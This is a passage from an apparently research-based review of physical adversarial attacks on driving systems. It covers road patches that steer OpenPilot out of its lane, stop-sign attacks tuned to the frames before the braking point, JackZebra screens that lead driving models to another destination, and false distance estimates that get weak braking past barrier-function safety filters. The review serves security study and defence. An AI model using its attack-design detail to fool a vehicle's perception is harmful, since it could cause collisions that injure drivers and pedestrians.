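Here v is the speed, t is the time since the attack took effect, and c is the rate at which the curvature of the path increases, about 0.011 per metre per second in this example. The car is 9 centimetres off course after half a second and 73 centimetres off after one second, or 20 frames.

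The steering limit works well against a brief glitch but poorly against a patch that stays in view, because it restricts the size of each steering change without checking where the changes take the car. It also slows recovery, because the software can't straighten the wheel any faster than it turned it.

### Frames that the patch itself changes

By the time a car drifts out of its lane in this way, it is pointing several degrees to one side, so the patch has to keep working as the car's view changes. Sato and colleagues therefore used a motion model to predict a whole drive for each candidate patch. The model treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel, and takes its steering from OpenPilot's own lane detector and controller, which process each altered frame in turn. After the last frame, the program averages the gradients over all the frames, giving more weight to those in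 which the patch looks larger, and uses the result to adjust the patch.

To check whether the full method was necessary, the researchers compared it with two simpler attacks. One kept the same lane-bending objective but replaced the predicted drive with random shifts and rotations of the patch in a single frame. The other drew a solid white line across the same area of road, in the best position found by an exhaustive search. The table shows how often each attack pushed the car out of its lane.

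| Length of road covered | Dirty Road Patch | Random views of one frame | White line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

Since the single-frame attack had the same objective, most of the difference in the first two columns should come from modelling the car's motion. The advantage is greatest for short patches, which appear in fewer frames, so each frame matters more.

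The white line was a more powerful version of Keen Lab's attack, which used stickers covering less than 5 metres of road. The line's low success rate at 12 metres suggests that a short fake line does little when real lines are visible. But these tests used OpenPilot, and Tesla's network may respond differently.

### Eighty drives on altered recordings

The main experiment used recordings that human drivers made in a Toyota RAV4 between San Jose and San Francisco. Sato and colleagues selected 40 ten-second clips with no traffic close ahead, half from highways and half from local roads. They attacked each clip twice, trying to steer the car left once and right once, which gave 80 scenarios.

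An attack succeeded if the car reached the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds. The RAV4 is about 2.13 metres wide with its mirrors, which leaves 0.735 metres on either side in a 3.6-metre highway lane and 0.285 metres in a 2.7-metre local lane. The patches were 5.4 metres wide, which is more than a full lane, and up to 36 metres long. They were grey and mottled like a dirty road repair, and preserved any real lane lines they covered.

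The faintest patches succeeded in 97.5% of the 80 scenarios, in an average of 0.903 seconds. Two versions that were easier to see succeeded in all 80, in just under 0.89 seconds. By the formula above, a car at 45 mph needs at least 0.73 seconds to drift 0.285 metres, so the patches made the car use much of the steering speed that OpenPilot allowed.

The attack still succeeded at least 95% of the time when the researchers added errors to the car's predicted movements that put it an average of 1 metre from the path used to design the patch. Covering about half the area still gave a success rate of 93.8%. The method also worked on two older OpenPilot networks, with success rates of 90% and 100%, but a patch made for one version worked on another only 63% of the time on average. An attacker would therefore benefit from knowing which version a car runs. None of five simple ways of filtering the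 camera image stopped the patch without also disrupting normal driving.

In all 80 of these scenarios, the researchers inserted the patches digitally and used a motion model to calculate where the car would have gone.

### Would a driver notice in time?

The 2.5-second limit comes from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. The handbook's figure is for braking, but Sato and colleagues argue that taking back the steering from an automated system is comparable. They also think drivers may need longer than 2.5 seconds, and cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash 6.2 seconds after Autopilot stopped working.

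A driver with both hands on the wheel could well react faster. But even with the 1.2-second reaction time cited in the Tesla work, the car would cross the line before the driver acted. If the patch kept the steering turning at its maximum rate, a car travelling at 45 mph would be about 1.3 metres off course by then. The driver might still avoid a crash, depending on what is in the next lane.

Sato and colleagues studied whether drivers would notice the patch and take over before it had any effect. They showed 100 online participants a series of still images from the driver's seat and asked at each one whether they would take control. At 2.5 seconds before the car would leave its lane, fewer than 20% chose to take over, even with the most conspicuous patch. For the two fainter patches, the figure was below 15%, about the same as for a plain road repair.

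Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle*, acknowledge that these participants may not represent ordinary drivers, because the study accepted only people who would leave the system in control on the same road without a patch. They also consider whether the odd-looking surface might alert drivers and shorten their reaction time. The patch takes effect about 1 second before the car leaves the lane, and moving the hands takes 0.75 seconds, so even an alerted driver would have only about a quarter of a second to realise that something was wrong. This argument is more persuasive than the survey, since answering a question about a still image is very different from supervising a moving car.

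### Printed paper and a simulator

A digitally inserted patch is never printed, lit or photographed, and any of these steps could make a physical attack fail. Sato and colleagues tested these steps separately by laying a printed patch on a 1:12 scale road, also printed on paper, and pointing OpenPilot's own camera unit at it from a tripod.

In this setup, OpenPilot output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, compared with the 23.4 degrees predicted from the digital design. Without the patch, it output 0.9 degrees to the right. With the patch, the angle stayed between about 20 and 25 degrees under 12 lighting conditions, and between about 23 and 26 degrees from 45 camera positions. The camera's automatic exposure helped the attacker by evening out most of the brightness differences.

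The brightest condition was 1,210 lux, similar to midday under heavy cloud. Bright sunlight is around 100 times stronger. The camera also stood still for each measurement, so the experiment tested only whether a printed patch can produce the intended steering command from a given position, not whether a series of such commands would steer a car out of its lane.

The researchers connected OpenPilot version 0.6.6 to a driving simulator and tested the attack in two scenes. In one, a car travelling at 65 mph had a concrete barrier to its left. In the other, a car travelling at 45 mph had a truck approaching in the opposite lane. They started the car from 18 positions in each scene, some close to the edge of the lane, and ran each case 10 times. Under attack, the car hit the barrier or the truck every time, whereas without an attack it stayed within about 2 centimetres of its course.

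The simulation ran the full closed loop, but its conditions favoured the attacker. The patch was 70 metres long, nearly twice as long as the longest one in the recorded drives, and the simulated car had no emergency braking or collision warning.

### Ten runs in a Toyota Camry

Sato and colleagues then installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry to test whether the usual safety features would prevent a collision. They drove at 28 mph, the lowest speed at which OpenPilot would engage on that car, along a little-used dead-end road. Cardboard boxes just outside the lane represented a barrier or an oncoming vehicle.

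The researchers changed OpenPilot's code to replace its real lane outputs with a sequence of false ones, saved from the simulator at the same speed. They put no patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all 10 attacked runs, five times with its front and five times with its side. It touched nothing in the 10 runs without an attack.

The safety features failed for different reasons. OpenPilot's lane departure warning did not trigger because it used the same lane detector as the steering. If the detector wrongly shows the lane bending left, a car drifting left appears well centred, and the warning is calculated from that false position. A second check on the car's position adds little protection against such an attack unless it uses a separate source of information.

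Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were Toyota's own systems and did not depend on OpenPilot's lane detector. But they respond to imminent collisions, and a car leaving its lane may not face one until very late. The collision warning sounded in five of the 10 runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. At 28 mph, the car was then less than 6 metres from the boxes and would have needed about 9 metres to stop, even with hard braking.

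Emergency braking never activated. Sato and colleagues consulted the owner's manual and suggest that Toyota set the system to brake only when a collision is extremely likely, which avoids unnecessary sudden stops. The brakes might also have failed to activate for the boxes without any attack, since the researchers did not report a comparison in which someone drove the Camry straight at them. Cardboard reflects radar poorly, and a real truck or barrier would be easier to detect.

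Replaying saved outputs also broke the feedback loop between camera and steering. If the Camry had drifted from the simulated path, the false lanes would not have changed in response, as they would with a real patch. The experiment is good evidence that lane-detection errors of this kind can steer a car into an obstacle. The evidence that a patch can cause these errors for long enough comes from the recordings, the paper road and the simulator. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested the complete sequence with a real car and a full-size patch, because they lacked a private test track and could not engage OpenPilot at a lower speed.

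### Tests on newer systems

OpenPilot has changed a lot since 2019. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), Chen, Xiao and colleagues tested version 0.9.7, which uses neural networks to plan the car's path directly from camera images. They ran it in a simulator with emergency braking, collision and lane departure warnings, limits on unsafe commands, and a simulated driver who normally took 2.5 seconds to react.

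Attacks on steering remained hard to counter, although very alert simulated drivers prevented noticeably more accidents. Emergency braking could also prevent some sideways accidents, and Chen and colleagues stress the importance of giving it sensors the attacker has not corrupted.

The simulator's emergency braking may have been more helpful than a real car's. Heavy braking began when the time to collision, in seconds, fell below the car's speed in metres per second divided by 3.8. At the Camry's speed, it would have begun 3.3 seconds before hitting a stationary object, whereas the Camry's own system had not braked at all.

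Chen and colleagues altered the network's outputs directly, by amounts taken from earlier studies, including the one on the Dirty Road Patch. They did not put patches in front of the camera either, so their experiment shows what version 0.9.7 does after an attack has succeeded, but not whether a patch would still fool its network.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) comes closer to a complete test. Its attack uses patches of sunlight inside a shadow, which lane detectors can report as painted lines. The researchers searched for effective shapes with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, and scored the shapes on three published lane detectors. The patterns caused violations in up to 100% of simulated OpenPilot runs in two scenarios, a missed left turn and a head-on collision. The researchers then drove a real car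 fitted with a Comma 3X, a more recent camera unit from OpenPilot's developer. The car left its lane and hit a barrier.

Unlike in the Camry runs, a pattern on an actual road misled the camera in a moving car, and the car followed it. The attack is more like Keen Lab's fake lines than the Dirty Road Patch, because it imitates lane markings and does not depend on the target network's gradient. In a simulated driving study, 83.6% of participants failed to notice the patterns. The detectors rejected 58.5% to 68.0% of the false lanes when a defense tracked lane lines over time and discarded any that appeared suddenly.

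A Comma 3X is an add-on, so its vulnerability is weak evidence about the lane keeping that carmakers build in. A search of work published from 2024 to 2026 found no attack test on any carmaker's current lane-keeping software. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) still describes closed-loop tests on real hardware as a critical need. Such tests are possible even when the software is secret. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested four commercial car models on the roof of a parking structure, but only for how they read signs, not how they steered.

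## Does fooling the network mean that the vehicle misbehaves?

In lane keeping, fooling the network often makes the vehicle misbehave, because each false lane directly affects the steering. A car has more chances to recognise a sign or obstacle. At 25 mph, a stop sign first visible from 45 metres away stays in view for about four seconds, or about 80 frames at 20 frames a second. The car only has to recognise it reliably and early enough to stop. An attacker could therefore fool the network in most of those frames and the car could still stop in time. Researchers have argued since 2017 about how often this happens.

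### The objection from distance and angle

The stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on a stop sign in 2017 fooled a classifier in most frames from a moving car. Shortly before, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) had argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that printed attacks would not keep working as a car approached. They reasoned that a pattern that works at one distance should fail at others, so a car could take a majority vote over recent frames and stop correctly.

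Researchers printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, one attack cut the YOLO detector's recognition rate from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 metres, it made almost no difference (27% against 28%). They then attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames, but otherwise handled altered and unaltered prints about equally well.

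The evidence was weaker than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs, so there were few detections for an attack to prevent. None of the three attack methods optimised the pattern over different views, as expectation over transformation does. One pattern, made for a classifier, was more effective at the longer distance, where it reduced recognition from 30% to 7%. Lu and colleagues attributed this to its coarser texture. Some patterns can therefore fail at a distance while others still work.

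In their second paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested the stickers by running two ordinary detectors on the published images and videos of the altered signs. Both detectors found the signs about as well as unaltered ones. The sticker experiment had cropped its images closely, to 32 by 32 pixels, which removed most of the effect of distance. A detector instead draws its own boxes, which are never perfectly centred, so the pattern reaches the labelling step in many positions.

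The stickers were not designed for those detectors, however. In response, Eykholt and colleagues designed patterns for YOLO v2 in 2018 that prevented it from detecting a stop sign in most outdoor frames.

That showed that a printed sign can fool a detector. It was much weaker evidence about cars, because the videos covered distances only up to 30 feet (about 9 metres). A car travelling at 25 mph needs 10.4 metres to stop when braking hard, at 6 m/s², so it should already have been braking by the time it came within range of the demonstrated attack.

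### Stop signs in a closed loop

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested this on a complete driving system. They printed full-size signs for three published stop-sign attacks, which they paired with four detectors in five combinations. They filmed each sign from the driving lane at 4 to 45 metres and measured how often the detector found it in each of nine distance ranges. Then, as a simulated car approached a stop sign, they randomly deleted its detections of the sign to match the measured rates. The car used the planner from Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, and the speed controller from OpenPilot.

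The detectors missed the altered signs between 5.2% and 71.2% of the time, averaged over the distance ranges. The car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. In the conditions where it stopped properly for an untouched sign, no attack made it cross the stop line.

The object tracker, which carries each detected object over from one frame to the next, is much of the reason that fooling the network may not make the vehicle misbehave. A tracker starts a track after H consecutive detections and deletes it only after R consecutive misses (in Apollo, H = 4 and R = 6). Once the sign has a track, scattered misses don't delete it, so the attacker needs R misses in a row before the car reaches its braking point.

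At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. In the attack on the YOLO v3 detector at that speed, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames taken between 15 and 20 metres away. If each frame independently has a 9.6% chance of a miss, the probability of six misses in a row is less than one in a million.

The headline success rates are also less impressive when compared with the detectors' ordinary failure rates. The 71.2% figure is for YOLO v2, which could not detect even an untouched sign beyond 20 metres. Its average miss rate on the untouched sign, calculated the same way, was 66%. The attack therefore added about five percentage points, and most of its apparent success came from distances at which the detector would have failed anyway. For YOLO v5, the attack success rate was 41% and the miss rate on the untouched sign was 26%.

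Still, the zero depends partly on the simulation's assumption that detections are lost independently from frame to frame. A real pattern may cause misses in clusters, for instance when the sign reaches a certain size in the image. At 35 mph a car covers 5 metres in about six frames, so a single cluster could delete a track under Apollo's settings.

How hard the car brakes matters even more. The stopping distances that Wang and colleagues give for their main experiment imply deceleration of about 6 m/s², which passengers would find violent. When they varied the settings for one attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph, braking at 3.4 m/s² led to violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another self-driving system, while braking at 6 m/s² led to none with either. At 3.4 m/s², a car needs 36 metres to stop from that speed, and at such distances YOLO v5 has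 trouble detecting even unaltered stop signs.

The result doesn't hold for pedestrians either. In the same simulator, an existing attack that uses a pattern printed on a T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of runs on average, and in 60% to 100% at 35 mph, depending on the detector. For this test, the researchers added the pattern digitally to real video.

### Aiming at the frames that count

Wang and colleagues then used what they had learned to build a better attack. Earlier methods made the pattern robust to distance by showing the optimiser signs of many sizes, all equally often. But a camera on a moving car does not record all sizes equally often. If a sign of width L is at distance D, and the camera's focal length is f, its width in the image is

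s = Lf/D

At a constant speed v and a frame rate η, the number of frames per unit of image size is then

ηLf/(v·s²)

So the sign is small in many frames and large in very few. The first change was to sample the sign's size, s, in proportion to 1/s².

The second change was to drop the distances that cannot affect the outcome. Once the car is closer to the sign than its braking distance, about 20 metres at 35 mph, it cannot stop in time whatever the detector outputs. Beyond a certain range, the detector misses the sign even without an attack. The new attack concentrates on the distances in between. The table gives the percentage of frames in which YOLO v5 missed the sign.

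| Distance to sign | Untouched sign | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20–25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 35–40 m | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |

The original attack fails in the last few metres before the braking point, which gives the tracker time to pick up the sign. The redesigned attack nearly always hides the sign until it is too late to stop, and the car crossed the stop line in all ten runs at 35 mph.

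Across the six combinations of attack, detector and speed compared, the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70% with both changes. With only the realistic sizes it was 20%, and with only the restricted range it was 28%. Slower cars remained harder to attack because they can brake later, when the sign is large in the image. Against YOLO v5 at 25 mph, the redesigned attack never succeeded, and a smoother version of the pattern succeeded in one run in ten. For the T-shirt, the same approach raised the average collision rate from 47% to 82%.

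The 2017 objection was right about the attacks of its day but does not hold in general. Tracking and braking distance protect a car from an attacker who ignores them, but a better-informed attacker can use them to choose which frames to target. The redesigned attack is white-box, though, and needs an estimate of the car's braking distance and the range of its detector. Wang and colleagues did not try it on a real vehicle.

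### Commercial cars and their memory for signs

An attacker targeting commercial sign recognition usually has to develop the attack on another network and rely on it transferring, which can work. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving, but this was a single system, and it was unclear how typical it was.

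*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reports tests on four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the United States. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which gave five sign functions to test. The researchers recreated three published attacks for hiding signs and built each using two different detectors. They tried each of the 30 resulting combinations three times.

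The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two. Both successes hid a stop sign from the same car, the one that recognised both stop signs and speed limit signs, and none of the attacks hid a speed limit sign from it. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% when transferring attacks between research models.

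Part of the reason may be that many cars keep detected signs in memory. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute, and drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved in every trial as if the sign were still there. An ordinary object tracker drops an object within about three seconds, but these systems kept the sign until the car had passed its position.

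This changes the odds for an attacker. Suppose the approach to a sign contains m periods, each long enough for the car to store what it detects, and the attack succeeds in any one period with probability f. To hide a real sign, the attacker has to succeed in all of them. To make the car report a sign that isn't there, one success is enough:

hiding: f^m  appearing: 1 − (1 − f)^m

With f = 0.5 and five periods, hiding works 3% of the time and appearing 97%. When the researchers applied a version of this formula to white-box attacks on research detectors, two hiding attacks that had fooled the detector in about half of all frames succeeded only 5% to 7% of the time. Against other detectors, the third team's hiding attack succeeded 12% of the time and its appearing attack 64%. Like the tracking simulation, the formula treats the periods as independent, but the same pattern is present throughout,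 so the formula probably underestimates how often hiding works and overestimates how often appearing does.

Memory of signs can't fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled has it. Poor transfer between networks is a likelier reason, at least for the car without memory. The researchers could rule out map data because they had put up the signs temporarily on the roof of a parking structure.

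The location limited the tests to 5 mph, which made it harder for the attacks to succeed. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, and a single detection along the way could be enough for it to store the sign. At 35 mph, it takes 3.2 seconds. If an attack has a 0.9 probability of hiding the sign in any given second, and the seconds are independent, it has roughly a 10% chance of hiding the sign for 22 seconds and a 73% chance of hiding it for three. The two successful attacks must have worked very reliably, and some of the 28 that failed might have succeeded at normal road speeds.

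The test used real cars but measured only whether the right symbol appeared on the display. It therefore shows that an attack can deprive a driver of a warning. A person was driving, so none of the cars had to decide whether to stop. The test also covered only attacks that hide a sign. Attacks that make a car detect a sign that isn't there, which should benefit from memory, remain untested on these four cars.

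### A good score can hide a bad drive

Component tests can also be misleading when used to compare networks. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, compared four lane detectors of different designs, all trained on the same public dataset. The usual accuracy metric for this dataset counts a point on a lane line as correct if it is within 20 pixels of the true position, and a whole line as found if at least 85% of its points are correct.

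These thresholds do not determine how a car drives. If a detector shifts both lane lines 25 pixels to the left, every point counts as wrong and the accuracy is zero, but the lines are still parallel to the road and a car following them would travel straight, slightly off centre. If a detector bends the 15% of points closest to the car, the line still counts as found, although those points matter most for steering. The standard score also gives lines in neighbouring lanes the same weight as the two the car must stay between.

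The researchers attacked each detector with white-box and black-box versions of the Dirty Road Patch and with a line drawn on the road. Under the white-box patch, LaneATT's accuracy fell from 94% to 51%, while that of SCNN, the design that won the dataset's original competition, fell from 89% to 58%. The images show that the patch bent SCNN's lines sharply, even though SCNN looked more robust than LaneATT by accuracy. A third detector, PolyLaneNet, scored slightly lower than SCNN when the attack was to the left (76% against 79%), but its lines stayed roughly parallel to the real ones.

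Sato and Chen then connected the detectors to OpenPilot's steering and simulated the car's path on recorded drives. The detector with the best standard scores for robustness to attack was the least robust of the four in these simulations.

### A patch that watches the car

In a newer class of driving model, a single network replaces the separate detector and tracker. It takes in the camera image, the car's speed and navigation directions, and outputs the path the car should follow. An attacker therefore has no track to delete. The network also gets a new image many times a second, and each one is a chance to return to the right path.

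Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, deal with this by making the patch respond to the car. Their attack, JackZebra, uses a vehicle that drives about 12 metres ahead of the target with a screen and a camera on its rear. The attackers prepare five patches in advance, each optimised to make the target steer at a particular angle: 18 or 6 degrees to either side, or straight on. During the drive, software estimates the target's sideways distance l from the route that the attacker wants, and its heading error Δθ. It then calculates a correction

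Δφ = −k₁·l − k₂·Δθ

where k₁ and k₂ are fixed constants, and displays the patch that comes closest to it. This is ordinary feedback control, with patches in place of a steering wheel. If the target turns too little, the next patch asks for more.

The attacker aims to lead the car to a different destination without a crash or any obvious fault. Sun and colleagues tested 39 false routes, each with one to three junctions, in the CARLA simulator. They counted an attack as successful if the car came within about 6 metres of the attacker's destination. The attack succeeded on 34 routes against SimLingo, a vision-language driving model, and on 34 against TCP, a smaller network. Across both models, it succeeded in 25 of 26 attempts on routes with one junction and 20 of 26 on routes with three. The researchers blame most failures on simulator crashes, traffic lights and narrow roads.

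The lead vehicle, as well as the patches, may have contributed to the 34 successes, because driving models may tend to follow a car in front. Sun and colleagues report no simulated runs with the same lead vehicle and a blank screen for comparison. Their best evidence that the patches had an effect is that when the display changed, the target's steering moved in the intended direction 73% of the time for SimLingo and 78% for TCP, well above the 50% expected by chance.

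The attackers also had the target model's parameters, or those of a similar model, when they made the patches. In a smaller test on four routes, patches made for one version of TCP still led two other versions along 79% to 100% of the false route. That result favors attackers, but the models are closely related.

A filter that smooths image regions with suspiciously sharp detail reduced the number of successful attacks from 13 to 9 on 14 one-junction routes. In four of the five failed attacks, the targeted vehicle had already covered 98% or 99% of the false route, so the filter did little to protect a passenger.

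The physical test was much more modest. It used a Donkey Car, a small hobby robot, driving indoors behind another small car with a phone on its back to display the patches. The robot was instructed to go straight, and without a patch its steering averaged within 1.5 degrees of centre. In one room, the "left" patch pulled the steering to an average of 20.5 degrees left and the "right" patch to 13.1 degrees right. In a second room, the "right" patch pulled it 10 degrees right. The patches evidently still work when shown on a real screen and seen through a real camera. But the test had no junctions, traffic or navigation, so the evidence that patches can lead a car to another destination comes only from the simulator.

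### Vision-language driving models

Fernandez and colleagues, whose fixed patches led three vision-language models to make unsafe recommendations in about three-quarters of frames, also used the CARLA simulator. In one scene, a car approached a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h. In the other, it drove along a motorway at 85 km/h, and the patch was meant to make the model recommend turning right, into a concrete barrier.

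Unlike the original stop-sign attacks, these were strongest at the distances where the braking decision has to be made. They failed beyond 30 metres and closer than 5, but between 10 and 25 metres one model, OmniDrive, gave the unsafe recommendation in 82% to 91% of frames at the crossing. A car travelling at 30 km/h and braking at a comfortable 3.4 m/s² needs about 10 metres to stop.

The failures also came in long runs, the longest in each trial averaging between 6.2 and 7.8 frames, depending on the model and the scene. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that requiring three to five frames to agree would not help. However, their stated settings are not quite consistent. They report sampling a frame every half second from the moment the patch became visible, which on the motorway was at 80 metres. At 85 km/h a car covers that distance in 3.4 seconds, enough for about seven frames, yet they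 report 8 to 12 per trial. Either the car slowed down or the sampling was faster than they say, so it is unclear how many seconds the failures lasted.

A model could detect the danger and still fail to avoid it. Under attack, LeapVAD, which has a separate step for listing critical objects, mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames, more often than the other two models, but it recommended accelerating in 68.4%. These figures add up to 116.6%, so it must have done both in at least 16.6% of frames. A safety check that tests only whether the model has noticed the pedestrian would have passed those frames.

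The paper calls its experiments closed-loop, but it reports recommendations rather than collisions. A real car might combine several recommendations, or have emergency braking that overrides them. The stop-sign results are a reason for caution, because they show that the accident rate can be far lower than the rate of wrong frames.

### Would another sensor catch the error?

Many self-driving cars also carry LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A printed T-shirt that hides a pedestrian from a camera-based detector does not change the pedestrian's shape, so the laser pulses should still come back. LiDAR is therefore a strong defense against attacks that rely on a flat printed pattern, provided that the car acts on the LiDAR data.

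That depends on how the software combines the sensors' outputs. If it brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker must fool both to hide something but only one to cause a sudden stop. If it brakes only when both agree, fooling one is enough to hide an obstacle, while causing a stop requires fooling both. Designers worried about false alarms have a reason to choose the second rule, even though it makes hiding attacks easier.

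It is also possible to defeat both sensors at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues presented such an attack in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021). It uses a solid object instead of a flat print, because an object's shape affects the laser reflections as well as the image. Wang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that attack, cite it as evidence that comparing sensors is not a fundamental defence, though they think the comparison may make accidents harder to cause. Sun and colleagues point to another approach, in which the attacker sends false laser signals that are consistent with what the camera records. Both attacks require more than a printer, since the first needs a specially made object and the second needs active equipment aimed at the car.

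LiDAR helps less with signs. It can confirm that there is a plate on a post, but the number is painted on and doesn't change the plate's shape. A map could supply the speed limit, unless the sign is new or temporary. Of the 13 leading car brands that *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* found to offer sign recognition, 12 mentioned only a camera in their manuals and on their websites.

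The cars in the JackZebra simulations also had satellite positioning, motion sensors and a speedometer, and the navigation system supplied the next point on the correct route. In one run, the route turned left but the patch was meant to send the car straight on, and the car went straight on. The network had received the correct direction but could give the image more weight, and the attackers had optimised their patches to work even when the navigation signals varied. Sun and colleagues suggest checking the car's behaviour against its map, position and motion sensors over a longer stretch of road. This check would have to run outside the driving network so that a patch could not influence how much weight each source received.

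## How does a wrong state estimate get an unsafe action past a barrier function?

A barrier-function filter works from the estimated state, so an image that makes an obstacle look farther away than it is can lead the filter to accept braking that is too gentle. Whether the car then crashes depends on how large the error is and how long it lasts.

### Two sets of allowed actions

At any state, the barrier condition divides the available actions into allowed and forbidden ones. Let U(x) be the allowed set:

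U(x) = { u : dh/dt ≥ −α(h), with both sides calculated at x }

*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) points out that the safety theorem holds if every action comes from U(x), where x is the true state. The filter has only the estimate x̂, so it can only choose from U(x̂). *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) writes the estimate as x̂ = x + e, where e is an unknown error that depends on the state. The guarantee fails when e makes U(x̂) include an action that U(x) does not.

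Arnström and Teixeira (2024) call this failure "deactivation" in *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters*. An estimate deactivates the filter if at least one action is allowed at the estimated state x̂ but forbidden at the true state x. The term is slightly misleading because the filter keeps running and may still brake, but not hard enough.

Deactivating the filter doesn't cause an accident by itself, because the filter must still receive an unsafe command that it wrongly allows. Arnström and Teixeira describe a second step in which the attacker also corrupts the controller's command. With camera-based cruise control, the attacker may not need that step, because the false distance reaches the controller as well as the filter. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, distance errors above 10 metres made OpenPilot's cruise control accelerate suddenly.

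An estimate with a larger h usually has a larger allowed set, because the condition lets h decrease faster when h is large. In *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024), Arnström and Teixeira extend the definition to other filters, including those based on reachability, and rely on the same tendency for more actions to be safe further from the boundary.

### An obstacle 22 metres away

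Suppose that a car is approaching a stationary obstacle and that its barrier function is

h(x) = d − 2 − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the car's speed and a is its hardest braking, 6 m/s². The last term is the stopping distance, so h is the gap that would remain after full braking, less a 2-metre buffer. If the car brakes at b, the margin changes at the rate −v + vb/a. With α(h) = h, the barrier condition becomes

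b ≥ a(1 − h/v)

At 15 m/s the stopping distance is 18.75 metres. With the obstacle 22 metres away, h is 1.25 and the filter requires braking of at least 5.5 m/s². If the image makes the estimated distance 27 metres, the filter computes h as 6.25 and requires only 3.5 m/s². It then accepts braking from 3.5 up to, but not including, 5.5 m/s², which it would reject if it had the true distance.

If the cruise control commands a constant speed, the filter chooses 3.5 m/s², the permitted action closest to that command. This is also the most dangerous action in the false set, so the filter's minimal interference, normally an advantage, increases the danger here.

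At this speed, each metre of overestimated distance lowers the required braking by 0.4 m/s². An error in speed can lower it more. If the distance is right but the software estimates the closing speed as 12 m/s instead of 15, it computes h as 8 and the required braking drops to 2 m/s². A car can measure its own speed at the wheels, but it may have to use the camera to estimate its closing speed to another moving vehicle.

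The barrier condition has a part that does not depend on the action, A(x), and a part that multiplies it, B(x). Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, separate the two to find where an error enters. A simplified version of their equation is

A(x) + B(x)u = [A(x̂) + B(x̂)u] + [A(x) − A(x̂)] + [B(x) − B(x̂)]u

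The filter keeps the first bracket non-negative but has no direct access to the other two. In the braking example, only the distance is wrong, so the second bracket is −5 and the third is zero.

The third bracket matters when the car can steer. Suppose an obstacle is slightly to the right of the car's path, but the estimate places it equally far to the left. The estimated distance is correct, so the estimate may not overstate the safety margin, but the filter still allows the car to steer right, into the obstacle.

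This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. Rober and colleagues sent a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot through a field of obstacles while its position estimate drifted, and a standard barrier-function filter let it collide.

### When does the car hit the obstacle?

A single wrong frame costs the braking car very little. To see how long the error must last, suppose that the distance always looks 5 metres too long, that the speed is correct, and that the brakes respond instantly. The filter makes the apparent margin decay as 6.25e^(−t), so the true margin is

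h(t) = 6.25e^(−t) − 5

The true margin reaches zero after 0.22 seconds, or about four frames at 20 frames a second. After that, the car can't stop with the full 2-metre buffer, but it can still stop short of the obstacle until the margin reaches −2 at 0.73 seconds, or about 14 frames. The table shows what happens if the distance estimate becomes correct at different times and the car then brakes as hard as the filter requires, up to 6 m/s².

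| Correct distance returns after | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.2 s | stops 2.0 m from the obstacle |
| 0.5 s | stops 0.8 m from the obstacle |
| 1.0 s | hits it at 2.9 m/s |
| 1.5 s | hits it at 4.4 m/s |
| never | hits it at 5.2 m/s (19 km/h) |

An overestimate that never exceeds 2 metres would at most use up the buffer. If every distance looks 23% too long, 22 metres also becomes 27, but the error shrinks as the car approaches. The filter then applies full braking after about 1.2 seconds, and the car stops 0.4 metres short of the obstacle. An attacker therefore needs an error that stays large at close range, where the obstacle fills more of the image.

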